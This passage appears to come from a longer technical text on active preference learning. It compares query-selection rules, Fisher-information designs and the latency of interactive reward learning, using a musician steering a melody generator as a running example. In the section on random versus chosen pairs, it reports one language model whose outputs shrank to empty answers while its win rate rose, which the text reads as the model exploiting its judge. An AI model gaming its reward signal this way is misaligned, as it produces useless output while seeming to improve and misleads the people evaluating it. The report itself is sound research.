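| Wilde and colleagues | Conditions marked on a map | Simulated |
| Lindner and colleagues | Noisy measurements of the constraint | Simulated |

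The large sets of human labels concern safety, on which many people share roughly the same standard. These sets are good evidence that labels can determine a threshold, but they don't show how many labels are needed to learn one person's taste.

### Four answers and a ranked list

If a ranking already exists, the musician can find her threshold with very few labels. Given 15 melodies ranked from best to worst, she might use none of them, only the best one, the best two, and so on up to all 15, which makes 16 possibilities. Each label records whether she would use a particular melody and can halve the remaining possibilities, so four labels are enough.

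Suppose she would use only the best five of the 15 melodies. The system plays the eighth and she rejects it, so at most seven are acceptable. She then accepts the fourth, rejects the sixth and accepts the fifth, which puts the threshold between the fifth and the sixth. Listening to those four melodies takes about two minutes. Ranking all 15 would take at least 41 comparisons, or 44 minutes, but a reward model that she has already trained can rank them instead.

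This calculation assumes that she never makes a mistake. If one answer in ten is wrong, all four are right only 66% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority raises this to 89% but takes 12 answers, and asking five times raises it to 97% but takes 20. Repeats help only if her mistakes are independent, and she will probably remember what she said about a melody a minute ago. Asking about several different melodies with similar scores would be better.

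A person judging items is also more likely to make mistakes near the threshold, where it is hardest to decide. Lindner and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for a person or instrument that returns a noisy measurement of an item's distance from the threshold. The number of measurements needed to tell which side the item is on grows with the inverse square of that distance. For a single item, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a 5% chance of error, their lower bound is about 4 measurements at a distance of 1, 17 at 0.5 and 424 at 0.1.

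Their algorithm reduces the number of questions by skipping items that can't affect the result. It queries only items that are not yet known to be acceptable or unacceptable and that would beat the best item already known to be acceptable. This works well for someone who wants one good melody, but the musician wants to constrain everything the generator produces, so she needs to know the threshold.

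She doesn't need it exactly, though, because a mistake about a borderline melody costs her little. Instead of a strict search, the system can fit b to all her labels with the formula

$$P[\text{she would use }x]=\text{logistic}\big(r(x)-b\big).$$

If the reward model's scores are right and every question is about a melody close to the threshold, the standard error of b after n answers is about 2/√n, which is 0.5 after 16 answers and 0.2 after 100. An estimate within 0.5 of the true value is accurate enough to be useful, because the chance that she would use a melody exactly on the estimated threshold is then between 38% and 62%.

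However, the threshold may change. After an hour of listening, she may become more demanding about every melody by the same amount. Her comparisons would not reveal this, because the gaps between her scores would stay the same. The system would have to ask her again which melodies she would use.

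## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

The musician can make about 56 comparisons in an hour of listening, and some pairs would barely improve the reward model. If one melody is plainly worse, the system could have predicted her answer. If the two are nearly identical, her answer is hard to predict but reveals little about any other melody. A query selection rule is a way to estimate, before she listens, which pair would improve the reward model most.

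### How much one answer is worth

Information theory measures an answer by the uncertainty it removes. For a question with two possible answers, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

where p is the probability of one of the answers. Entropy is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals one bit, so no answer to "which is better?" can supply more than that. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, blame this limit for the thousands of questions that reward models often need. Fifty-six perfect answers can tell apart at most 2<sup>56</sup> different tastes. If a reward model had 512 weights and each could only be positive or negative, it could already represent 2<sup>512</sup>.

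Real answers carry less than a bit because people are inconsistent. Suppose the system knows that the rewards of two melodies differ by 1, but not which melody is better. The musician picks the better one 73% of the time, so her answer supplies 1 − H(0.73) = 0.16 bits. Collecting one bit takes more than six such answers.

It may seem that the system should ask whichever question has the most uncertain answer. That can fail badly. Suppose three equally plausible reward models each predict the chance that she prefers melody A to melody B, for two different pairs:

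| Predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average of the entropies | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

Her answers to the two pairs are equally uncertain. For the pair in the top row, the uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement between the models, and her answer helps to settle it. If she picks A, the model that predicted 0.9 becomes 60% likely to be the right one, and the model that predicted 0.1 drops to 7%. For the pair in the bottom row, all the models give A a 50% chance, so they remain equally plausible whatever she answers, and the minute she spends on it is wasted.

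### The rule of 2017

Christiano and colleagues chose their questions by disagreement. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it would show. For each pair, its three networks predicted which clip the person would prefer, and the system showed the pairs with the highest variance,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(p_m-\bar p\big)^2,$$

where p<sub>m</sub> is network m's prediction, p̄ the average and M the number of networks. The variance is 0.107 for the top row of the table and zero for the bottom row, so the rule makes the right choice there.

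Variance and expected information can rank comparisons differently. Predictions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have a variance of 0.027 and an expected information of 0.08 bits. Predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.31 have a lower variance, 0.020, but a higher expected information, 0.15 bits. The disagreement rule would select the first comparison, even though the second is more informative.

To test the rule, the researchers chose pairs at random instead and kept the rest of the method the same. They used synthetic answers, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement performed worse than choosing at random. The researchers called the rule a crude approximation and thought a system should ideally estimate the value of the information in each answer, which they left to future work.

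The experiment does not identify the cause of the harm, but several are plausible. Three networks give only a rough estimate of variance. When the system picks many pairs at once, the top candidates may resemble one another, so their answers repeat the same information. Networks also tend to disagree about unusual examples. A melody of one long trill might produce the widest disagreement, but her opinion of it would hardly help to score ordinary melodies.

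### The cost of an answer

An estimate in the same paper seems to weaken the case for choosing questions carefully. Training on a game took about a day on a machine that rented for about $700 a month, so the computing cost about $25. Giving 5,000 answers took about five hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. A rule that halved the number of questions would have saved about $18, but it would have lost money overall if it needed another day of computing.

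This reasoning holds for a laboratory that can hire more people. But only the musician can supply her own answers, and 5,000 comparisons of whole melodies would take her 89 hours. The 2017 machine cost about a dollar an hour, so it would make sense to run it for several hours to save her one hour of work. Some laboratories are in a similar position. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, mention medical assistance, where every label may need an expert's careful judgement.

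### Asking for the most information

The calculation in the table of three models is a small case of a general rule. If θ stands for the reward model's weights, Q for a possible question and y for the answer, the system asks the question with the largest

$$I(\theta;y\mid Q)=H(y\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y\mid\theta,Q)\big].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew her taste exactly. The difference, called the information gain, is the uncertainty that her answer can remove.

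To use the rule, the system needs a range of plausible reward models and not just the best-fitting one. A Gaussian process, the kind of model that Zhou, Koyama and colleagues used to search for melodies, provides this directly. It describes the gap between the scores of melodies a and b by a bell curve whose variance is

$$s^2=k(a,a)+k(b,b)-2k(a,b),$$

where k(a, b) is larger when the model expects the two scores to rise and fall together. Suppose each score has a variance of 1 and the expected gap is zero. If the melodies are near-copies with k(a, b) = 0.95, then s² = 0.1 and the answer is worth about 0.02 bits. If they are unrelated and k(a, b) = 0, then s² = 2 and the answer is worth about 0.22 bits. The chance that she picks a is 50% in both cases, but one question is about twelve times as informative as the other.

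Neural networks have too many weights to be handled the same way. Tracking how the errors in 5,000 weights vary together would require a table of 25 million numbers. Zhou and Biyik's method, Preference EKF, briefly trains a network on eight initial answers, records how the weights change, and extracts the 200 directions in which they change most. From then on it adjusts the network only along those directions, so the table shrinks to 40,000 numbers.

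After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates the estimate. Engineers use such filters to track a moving object from noisy measurements. The object here is the list of 200 numbers, μ, and the measurement is the person's answer:

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=\mu_{\text{old}}+K(y-\hat y),$$

where y is 1 or 0 for the actual answer, ŷ is the predicted probability of a 1, and K (the gain) sets the size of the correction. K is larger when the estimate is uncertain and when a small change in it would noticeably alter the prediction. Take a single direction, with Zhou and Biyik's setting of 0.07 for both the initial variance and the noise in an answer. If a unit step along this direction changes the score gap by 2 and the model predicts 0.5, K is 0.4. A preference for the first clip then moves the estimate by 0.2, and its variance falls from 0.07 to 0.056. Had the model already predicted 0.95, the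 same answer would have moved the estimate by only 0.005.

The filter keeps a full Gaussian distribution over the 200 numbers, so the program can draw any number of plausible reward models from it to calculate the information gain.

### What Preference EKF gained from choosing

Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and crossing a maze. It could pick 60 questions per task from a pool of 150,000. A program answered the questions and got about 5% to 15% of them wrong. The researchers compared Preference EKF with four older ways of representing uncertainty, and ran each with random questions and with questions chosen by information gain. They measured how quickly each reward model learned to predict answers to other questions.

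| Representation of uncertainty | Gain from choosing questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Bell curve around one trained network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampled weights in the last layer only | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Preference EKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with parts switched off at random | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble, the method closest to the 2017 one, benefited most from choosing its questions. Preference EKF benefited so little that the difference could be chance. But it beat the ensemble by 0.05 when both chose their questions, so even with random questions it must have been about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. A better representation of uncertainty helped more than better questions did. In a smaller test with five sampled models each, Preference EKF gave a typical unseen answer a probability of 80%, against 60% for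 the ensemble. With 100 models each, the figures were 77% and 73%.

The choice of rule mattered too. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with disagreement, the active version of Preference EKF no longer did better than the random version, and it did much worse on two of the tasks. This fits the mixed results of 2017.

There are two reasons for caution. More accurate reward models did not produce better behaviour when the researchers trained controllers on them; all the methods led to similar performance. And with crowdsourced comparisons from real people, every method predicted poorly and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's members wanted different things, which a single bell curve cannot represent. That explanation would not apply to the musician, who is one person, but the favourable results all come from comparisons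 made by programs.

### Planning the questions in advance

A system can also plan a whole set of questions before the person answers any. Statisticians call this optimal experimental design, and the usual tool is the Fisher information matrix. If the score is a weighted sum of features and the two outputs in a pair differ by the feature vector d, the pair adds

$$p(1-p)\,dd^{\top}$$

to the matrix, where p is the chance that the person prefers the first. The inverse of the total approximates the squared errors in the fitted weights.

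Suppose there are two features and time for 32 questions, each pair differs by 1 in a single feature, and both answers to every question are equally likely. Each answer then adds 0.25 to the information about that feature's weight. With 16 questions on each feature, the information about each weight totals 4, so each weight has a variance of 0.25. With 31 questions on one feature and one on the other, the variances are 0.13 and 4. An A-optimal design minimises the sum of the variances, so it splits the questions evenly. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which is 16 for the even split and 1.9 for the uneven one, so it also splits them evenly. A V-optimal design minimises the error on a particular set of later predictions.

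Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, applied this to a text-to-image generator. Their system, ED-PBRL, builds four prompts at a time, phrase by phrase. At every step it shows the user the four resulting images, and the user picks the best. The reward model is a weighted sum of 768 features from CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

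The chance p depends on the taste that the system has yet to learn, so when planning questions, Schacht and colleagues treat all four choices as equally likely. The information in a question then depends only on how widely the four options differ. There are too many possible prompts to consider one by one, so the researchers optimise how often each of the four prompt-builders uses each phrase at each step. They prove that any local optimum of this problem is also the global optimum, so a standard algorithm can find the best plan. For about 5,000 phrases, the algorithm took ten minutes on one graphics card.

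They also prove that the squared error in the weights is at most (1 − r)<sup>−4</sup> times the inverse of the information matrix, where r measures how far the estimate can lie from the truth and must be below 1. For r = 0.5, this factor is 16. The proof therefore supports the approach when the estimate is already fairly close to the truth, but it does not guarantee a good result from the first few answers.

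### Simulated tastes in images

No person supplied the measured results for ED-PBRL. In one set of experiments, the "user" was a formula that favoured images close to a sentence such as "An image with warm colors depicting bright sunshine". Planned questions recovered these tastes with fewer answers than random ones did. In another, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received a description of a style and picked the best of four images. After 300 choices, the researchers checked how often the learned reward predicted a further 60, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

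| Style | Planned questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk | 81.1% | 52.8% |
| Ancient | 71.7% | 48.9% |
| Noir | 47.2% | 51.7% |
| Landscape | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| Forest | 45.0% | 67.8% |
| Average of all ten styles | 60.4% | 51.1% |

Planned questions did better than random ones in all of the ten styles except noir, landscape and forest. The average gain of 9.4 percentage points is about 1.8 times its standard error across styles, so it is not significant by the usual standard. Planning helped most when there were few answers. With 60 answers instead of 300, accuracy stayed near 60% with planned questions but fell with random ones, so the other 240 planned questions hardly improved the reward model.

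One real participant, who liked "foresty images with a lot of green", also answered questions from both versions. Schacht and colleagues show the resulting pictures but give no measurements.

The musician would need almost eleven hours of listening to make 300 choices among four melodies, and about two hours to make 60. A fixed plan has the practical advantage that the system can compute it before she starts. However, the system cannot use what she reveals during the session unless it stops to plan again, as the paper suggests for an adaptive version.

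### How many comparisons are enough

Theory can show how many comparisons a good choice of questions might save. Suppose the musician wants to rank 15 melodies and never makes a mistake when comparing two. If any order is possible, she needs at least 41 comparisons. Now suppose her score is a weighted sum of two features. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order, so her taste can be described by a direction, or a point on a circle.

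Each of the 105 possible pairs divides the circle in half, because one melody wins for half of the directions and the other wins for the rest. The pairs cut the circle into at most 210 arcs, and each arc corresponds to one ordering of the melodies. The first answer leaves at most 105 arcs. If the system then always asks about the pair that divides the remaining arcs most evenly, seven more answers are enough to leave one arc, for a total of eight comparisons.

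Random questions are much less efficient. To be sure of the exact order, the system has to ask about the two pairs whose boundaries enclose the right arc, which takes 71 random questions on average. But she rarely needs an exact order. If the boundaries are evenly spread, eight random questions narrow her taste to about 40 degrees of the circle on average, and 56 narrow it to about 6 degrees. Eight chosen questions narrow it to less than 2 degrees. Choosing questions well helps a lot at the beginning, but by the end of an hour, random questions are accurate enough for most purposes.

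More features require more comparisons. With ten features and 1,000 melodies, the one-bit limit implies roughly 150 comparisons, compared with about 8,500 if any order were possible. At 56 comparisons an hour, she would need almost three hours, even if she made no mistakes and the system always found the perfect question.

Mistakes raise these numbers, above all for melodies that she likes almost equally. If two scores differ by only 0.1, it takes about 1,100 answers to the same question to learn which melody she prefers with a 5% chance of error. Zhao and Jun build their method around this difficulty. They want a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair in a collection, and they divide the questions among the pairs in proportions λ that minimise

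$$\max_{z}\ \frac{\sqrt{z^{\top}H(\lambda)^{-1}z}}{|z\cdot\theta^*|}.$$

Here z is the difference in features between the two answers in a pair, θ* is the vector of true weights, and H(λ) is the Fisher information the questions would provide. The numerator is the uncertainty about the gap between the two answers' scores, and the denominator is the true size of that gap.

Older designs minimise only the uncertainty. If the system estimates one gap at 3 ± 2 and another at 0.2 ± 0.5, they would choose comparisons that narrow the first estimate, because its error is larger. Zhao and Jun would narrow the second, because 3 ± 2 lies entirely above zero and the winner is already clear. The ideal division depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so their algorithm approximates it as answers arrive. They prove that, when the gaps are bounded, the main term in the number of labels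 it needs is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. They also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference data.

This is consistent with the example in which three models all predicted 0.5. Those models all predicted a tie, so there was nothing left to learn, whereas with an estimate of 0.2 ± 0.5 it is still uncertain which melody wins. Still, predicting every pair correctly is a poor goal for the musician. If two melodies are nearly tied, putting them in the wrong order does her almost no harm, so the system should not ask her for hundreds of comparisons to find the right order.

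### When random pairs did as well

The strongest evidence against choosing questions comes from language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which fits a generator to comparisons without a separate reward model. The models kept producing new answers during training, and other models compared them. One version picked pairs of answers at random, while the other first picked the prompts for which the model's answers were most uncertain, and then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward.

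The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the model's answers after this training to its answers before it. They also tracked accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. They tried 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs of each and the same number of labels for random and chosen pairs. Random pairs led to a higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all six with a judge from the GPT-5 family, and chosen pairs did in the other 10.

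| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, chosen | Change in test accuracy, random | Change in test accuracy, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
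| Instructions, Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 43% | 62% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

The changes in accuracy are in percentage points. In the Gemma row, some runs with random pairs collapsed, but none with chosen pairs did. Oh and colleagues suggest that choosing pairs may protect fragile models from such failures. However, the bottom two rows show large average drops in accuracy with chosen pairs too, so the protection is unreliable.

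In one run, Gemma-2B's answers to 16 test prompts grew shorter until all of them were empty, while the win rate rose above 70%. A higher win rate in this study can therefore mean that the model exploited its judge more successfully, so the selection rule with the higher win rate may not be the better one.

A cycle of collecting data and updating the model also took much longer with chosen pairs (181 seconds) than with random ones (9 seconds). Since the chosen pairs brought no consistent gain, Oh and colleagues see little reason to use them by default.

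### Whether the results conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome:

| | Christiano and colleagues | Schacht and colleagues | Zhou and Biyik | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What learns from the answers | Three neural networks | Weighted sum of 768 features | Small network, 200 directions | Language model, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Amount of data | 700 or 5,500 answers | 60 to 300 choices among four | 68 answers | 10,000 examples |
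| Rule for choosing | Disagreement | Fisher information | Information gain | Uncertain prompts, then largest predicted difference |
| Source of the answers | Program | GPT-4.1-mini | Program with errors | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Chosen against random | Worse on some tasks | Better in 7 of 10 styles | Clearly better for the ensemble, barely for the best method | Higher win rate in 10 of 27 combinations |

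The selection rule may be the most important difference. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one rule, which favours pairs with a large predicted gap. If the predictions are right, the answers to those comparisons are the easiest to guess and carry the least information. Zhao and Jun would choose nearly the opposite comparisons. So the negative result is good evidence against the rule that was tested, but weak evidence against choosing comparisons by information gain.

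The amount of data also matters, as the circle of tastes showed. Random questions can cover what matters when there are thousands of labels, but with only 60 they may miss something important. In the image study, planning the questions helped most when there were few answers, as is the case for the musician.

A small reward model also makes it easier to choose comparisons, because a program can calculate the model's remaining uncertainty. For a language model with billions of weights, the program has to use rough substitutes, such as the uncertainty of the model's answers.

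How much selection can help also depends on the pool of possible questions. If nine pairs in ten are useful, perfect selection can save at most a tenth of the questions, and if one in ten is useful, it can save nine tenths. Oh and colleagues think a modern language model already produces many useful pairs. The musician's generator may not. If she would use one melody in twenty, about 90% of random pairs contain two melodies she would refuse. Her answers about those pairs still help to rank bad melodies, but they do little to separate the good ones.

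This suggests that choosing the comparisons should help her more than it helped the language models. Well-chosen questions also greatly helped PrefGen search for a face, but a program answered those too. Of these studies, only Zhou and Biyik's measured the effect with human answers, and it found no gain from choosing. None of them has shown that choosing saves time for one person with one taste.

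Given that uncertainty, her system could choose most questions by information gain and draw the rest at random. It needs some random pairs anyway to check the reward model, because the other pairs are chosen to be hard to predict. A model that gets only 60% of those right may do much better on ordinary melodies.

### Asking for more than a choice

A choice between two outputs gives at most one bit, but other kinds of answer can give more. If the musician ranks four melodies, there are 24 possible answers, so her ranking can give up to 4.6 bits. Listening to all four takes 128 seconds, so she can supply at most 2.1 bits a minute, compared with 0.9 when she compares pairs.

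The Bradley–Terry model extends easily to such answers. Schacht and colleagues use the standard version for a choice among K options,

$$P[x_q\text{ is best}]=\frac{e^{r(x_q)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{r(x_k)}}.$$

If four melodies have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, she has a 64% chance of picking the highest. A ranking is a series of such choices, first among all four melodies, then among the remaining three, then between the last two. She has a 31% chance of ranking all four in the order of their scores, so a ranking is also more likely than a single pick to contain an error. In Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues' experiment with words, rankings took fewer answers than picking one word but no less time overall. Rankings may suit melodies better, unless she has to replay the melodies to remember which was which.

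ED-PBRL gets several answers from one set of outputs by asking for a comparison after each added phrase. The musician could compare two melodies after 4, 8, 12 and 16 bars, and give four answers in the 64 seconds that now yield one. She would have to judge the openings without knowing how the melodies continue, and her answers would overlap a good deal because each judgement includes the earlier bars. Schacht and colleagues prove that such answers carry at least a quarter of the information that separate judgements of each new part would, if the features of a partial output are the sum of its parts' features.

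She could also give a reason for her choice. If she prefers melody B to melody A and adds that B "leaps less", the system learns which weight to change. With eight features that could each be too high or too low, a reason could supply up to four more bits, and it takes only a few seconds to say. The system would need a way to connect her words to features of the music, and her stated reason may not be the real one. But giving a reason is easier than describing her whole taste, because she only has to explain the difference between two melodies she has just heard.

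## Learning while the user waits

A well-chosen question still wastes the user's time if the system takes minutes to find it. In each round, the system generates candidates and chooses a pair, the user looks or listens and then answers, and the system updates the reward model and the actor. If each round takes the user h seconds and the system m seconds, a session of n questions lasts n(h + m) seconds.

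### Fifty questions in seconds

Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per question, so 50 answers at 4 seconds each take 200 seconds. Suppose someone is steering one of the fast image generators that Eyring and colleagues used, which need about 0.2 seconds per image, and that the other machine steps take the times assumed here:

| Step | Seconds per question | Seconds in 50 questions |
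|---|---|---|
| Person looks and answers | 4 | 200 |
| Generate two images | 0.4 | 20 |
| Choose the pair | 0.1 | 5 |
| Update the reward model | 1 | 50 |
| Retrain the actor | 3 | 150 |
| Total | 8.5 | 425 |

The session lasts just over seven minutes, and the user spends more than half of it waiting. Retraining the actor causes most of the delay, but the system doesn't have to do it after every answer. If it retrains after every tenth answer, retraining takes 15 seconds in total and the session lasts 290 seconds, but the last few questions in each group of ten come from an actor that hasn't learned from the latest answers.

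The musician, by contrast, needs 53 minutes to hear fifty pairs of whole melodies, and the same machine steps would add only 7% to that. While she listens, the system can prepare a next question for each possible answer, then discard the ones it doesn't need. If she also says which of the two melodies she would use, there are six possible answers. Preparing a question for each takes 4.5 seconds, so all six would take 27 seconds, less than the 64 seconds she spends listening to each pair.

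### When a careful rule is too slow

A selection rule has to save more time in questions than it costs in computing. Suppose random questions take no time to choose and the person needs n<sub>r</sub> of them, while a careful rule needs only n<sub>c</sub> but takes m seconds each time. The careful rule is faster overall if

$$n_c(h+m) < n_r h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad m < \left(\frac{n_r}{n_c}-1\right)h.$$

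A rule that halves the number of questions can therefore take as long to choose each one as the person takes to answer it:

| Questions, random and chosen | Longest worthwhile choice, pictures (4 s per answer) | Longest worthwhile choice, melodies (64 s per answer) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 40 | 1 s | 16 s |
| 50 and 25 | 4 s | 64 s |
| 50 and 10 | 16 s | 256 s |

A rule that takes 10 seconds to choose each question and halves the number of questions would lengthen the picture session from 200 to 350 seconds, but shorten the melody session from 53 minutes to 31. The rule that Oh and colleagues tested on language models took 20 times as long per cycle as random selection and brought no consistent gain, so it would not reliably shorten a session, however long the answers took.

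The formula gives a second of waiting the same weight as a second of judging. Someone who is tired of judging may prefer to wait, but someone in the middle of writing a song may mind waiting more.

### Preparing the candidates in advance

*Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) describes a method that removes most of the time a user spends waiting for the machine in problems such as planning a delivery route. A planner may care about distance, time, fuel and how well the driver knows the roads, but be unable to say how much each should count. The method learns these weights from the planner's comparisons of routes. Older methods ran an optimisation program twice for every question to construct the two routes, which can be very slow because the number of possible routes grows quickly with the number of stops.

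Defresne and colleagues instead generated 10,000 random candidates before the session and chose every pair from this pool. They measured the average time to choose one question:

| Task | SetMargin (older method) | Choice Perceptron (older method) | Prepared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuring a computer | 1.9 s | 0.54 s | 0.004 s |
| Route with up to 10 stops | – | 0.24 s | 0.001 s |
| Route with up to 20 stops | – | 52.2 s | 0.004 s |
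| Route with up to 100 stops | – | over 300 s | 0.050 s |

SetMargin can't handle the routing task. With 20 stops, the other older method would add almost 44 minutes to a session of 50 comparisons, while using the pool adds a fifth of a second. Building the largest pool took less than 20 minutes and was done before the user arrived.

With a prepared pool, the system can also use selection rules that an optimisation program would find hard to apply. Defresne and colleagues trained an ensemble of 25 sets of weights and rated each candidate by

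$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu+\gamma\,\sigma, \qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{t},$$

where μ is the average score across the ensemble, σ measures disagreement within it and t is the number of the question. Suppose one route has an average of 0.8 and a disagreement of 0.1, and another has 0.5 and 0.6. At the second question the less familiar route rates higher, at 0.55 against 0.45. By the tenth, the better route leads by 0.73 to 0.51.

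The two highest-rated candidates are often almost identical, so the system sorted the routes into five groups by similarity in distance, time and other qualities, picked two groups at random, and paired the highest-rated candidate from each. When it chose pairs without using the groups, 98.3% of the pairs had both routes from the same group, and only 40% of simulated users were satisfied with the final route, compared with 100% when it used the groups.

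In the computer task, combining average score and disagreement worked better than using either alone. The final configuration fell 2.2% short of the best possible score with the combination, 2.7% with average score alone, and 8.0% with disagreement alone. This may be another reason the disagreement rule had mixed results in 2017, since a question about a bad candidate can be informative without helping to find a good one.

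The random pools in these experiments included candidates that broke the rules of the task. In the computer task, removing them raised the time to build the pool from 0.3 to 9.5 seconds and hardly improved the outcome. Defresne and colleagues can tolerate invalid candidates because an optimisation program enforces the rules when it constructs the final answer. In Owaki and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, leaving invalid wheels in the training data made the search worse. All the users in Defresne and colleagues' experiments were simulated, however, and real users might lose patience with absurd candidates.

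The musician's system could decode 10,000 melodies overnight. During the session it would only need to rescore their latent vectors, which takes little compute with a small critic. The pool would come from the unsteered generator, but she also has to judge melodies whose latent vectors the actor has moved. To include these, the system could replace part of the pool with new melodies each time she listens to a pair.

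### Choosing from twenty

A pool can also be small enough to search during a single request. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserAlign, which generates 20 texts or 40 images for one request and then compares them in pairs until it can pick one for the user. The user waits for generation only once, because the system generates the whole pool before the comparisons begin.

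UserAlign keeps a set of reward weights consistent with the user's answers. It compares the current favourite with whichever candidate could beat it by the largest margin under any weights in the set. It stops asking questions when that margin is small enough. To stop sooner, UserAlign treats every answer as correct, so each one rules out all the weights inconsistent with it.

Simple knockout comparisons could find the favourite among 20 candidates in 19 questions, or 76 seconds at 4 seconds each. UserAlign can need fewer questions because it uses an answer about one candidate to update its estimates for similar ones too. A version that allows for mistakes has a stronger guarantee, but Pădurean and colleagues found that it needed more questions.

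Because of this assumption, the session ends when the user contradicts herself. No weights remain that can explain all her answers, so the algorithm uses the ones that fit best. The favourite already has the highest score under those weights, so no candidate can beat it and the algorithm stops asking questions, although a contradiction would be a good reason to ask more. Stopping may be acceptable when the aim is to choose one picture. It is less suitable for learning a constraint, because the system would apply the same mistake to everything the generator makes afterwards.

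### Updating and refitting

After each answer, the system can make a small correction based on that answer alone, or refit the reward model to the whole record. The correction is faster, but it uses earlier answers only through the changes they have already made to the weights. Defresne and colleagues compared the two:

| Task | Shortfall, correcting | Shortfall, refitting | Questions needed, correcting | Questions needed, refitting |
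|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuring a computer | 4.9% | 2.2% | 70 | 50 |
| Route with up to 10 stops | 0.6% | 0.5% | 24 | 20 |

The shortfall is the gap between the final result and the best possible score. The last two columns count the questions needed to bring it below 10%. On the computer task, refitting saved 20 questions, or 80 seconds of answering at 4 seconds each, and took only about 4 seconds of training over the whole session. Even for routes with 20 stops, each round of training took less than a second.

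Refitting is this fast because the reward model is only a short list of weights. A neural network takes longer to refit, but a filter such as Preference EKF avoids refitting it after every answer. The musician's system could also correct the reward model as soon as she answers and refit it while she listens to the next pair.

The actor and critic also need retraining. Engel and colleagues used a small actor and critic that required thousands of times less computation per training step than the generator, so retraining them during a pause is plausible. Nobody has yet timed this with a reward learned from live comparisons.

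### Fifty rounds with four images

MultiBO (Rajagopalan et al., 2026) guides a diffusion model towards a target image over a longer session, for users who are willing to wait. It is used when someone has written the best prompt they can and the image is still wrong. For example, a user picturing the street where they grew up may recognise a closer image but be unable to describe what is missing.

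The diffusion model, SDXL, builds an image in 50 denoising steps, using self-attention layers to relate each part of the image to the others. MultiBO shifts, rotates, stretches and bends the features in these layers as if they were images. It applies the distortions only during the first fifth of the steps and only in the middle to later layers. Distorting the earliest layers often destroyed the image, while distorting the last ones hardly changed it.

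The search starts from random distortions. After each answer, a Gaussian process estimates how satisfied the user would be with other distortions, and the system calculates one promising candidate. It then takes four points between the current favourite and this candidate and varies them in the directions that seem to matter most. Zhou and colleagues' melody search used a similar path, but with three points and no added variation.

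The user may pick several of the four images. If S is the set shown and A the set picked, the formula for the answer is

$$P[A]=\frac{\exp\sum_{x\in A} r(x)}{\prod_{x\in S}\big(1+e^{r(x)}\big)-1}.$$

Suppose the four scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. The formula gives a 42% chance that the user picks exactly the two best images, and a 16% chance that they pick only the best one. If every score falls by 3, these chances become 8% and 62%. Adding a constant to every score therefore changes the predictions, unlike under the Bradley–Terry model. A score of zero now has a meaning, because an image that scores above zero is more likely than not to be picked.

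The musician could also set her threshold this way, by ticking every melody she would use. The formula includes the −1 because MultiBO's users have to pick at least one image. If she could tick none, the −1 would disappear and the formula would reduce to a separate yes-or-no label for each melody. However, she would have to judge each melody on its own, whereas MultiBO's users may pick an image only because the other three are worse.

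After 50 rounds, 30 volunteers compared the final images from eight methods and named the two closest to the target. Four of the eight show the range:

| Method | What guided it | Win rate | Mean rank (1 is best, 3 is outside the top two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBO | A person | 70.8% | 1.31 |
| MultiBO | A program that measured similarity to the target | 31.8% | 2.36 |
| DEMON, which searches the diffusion noise | A person | 15.6% | 2.67 |
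| IterComp | Training on more than 55,000 pairs of images | 6.5% | 2.81 |

The win rates of the eight methods are hard to interpret because they add up to 151%, whereas shares of first choices would add up to 100% and shares of top-two places to 200%. The mean ranks are easier to interpret and show the same large lead. The volunteers agreed with one another fairly well (0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1). IterComp had no information about the target, so its low rank shows only that general training can't replace a particular person's answers.

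More surprisingly, the person's images were slightly closer to the target than the program's, even on the program's own measure of similarity. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people switch their attention between the overall scene and small details, as the search requires.

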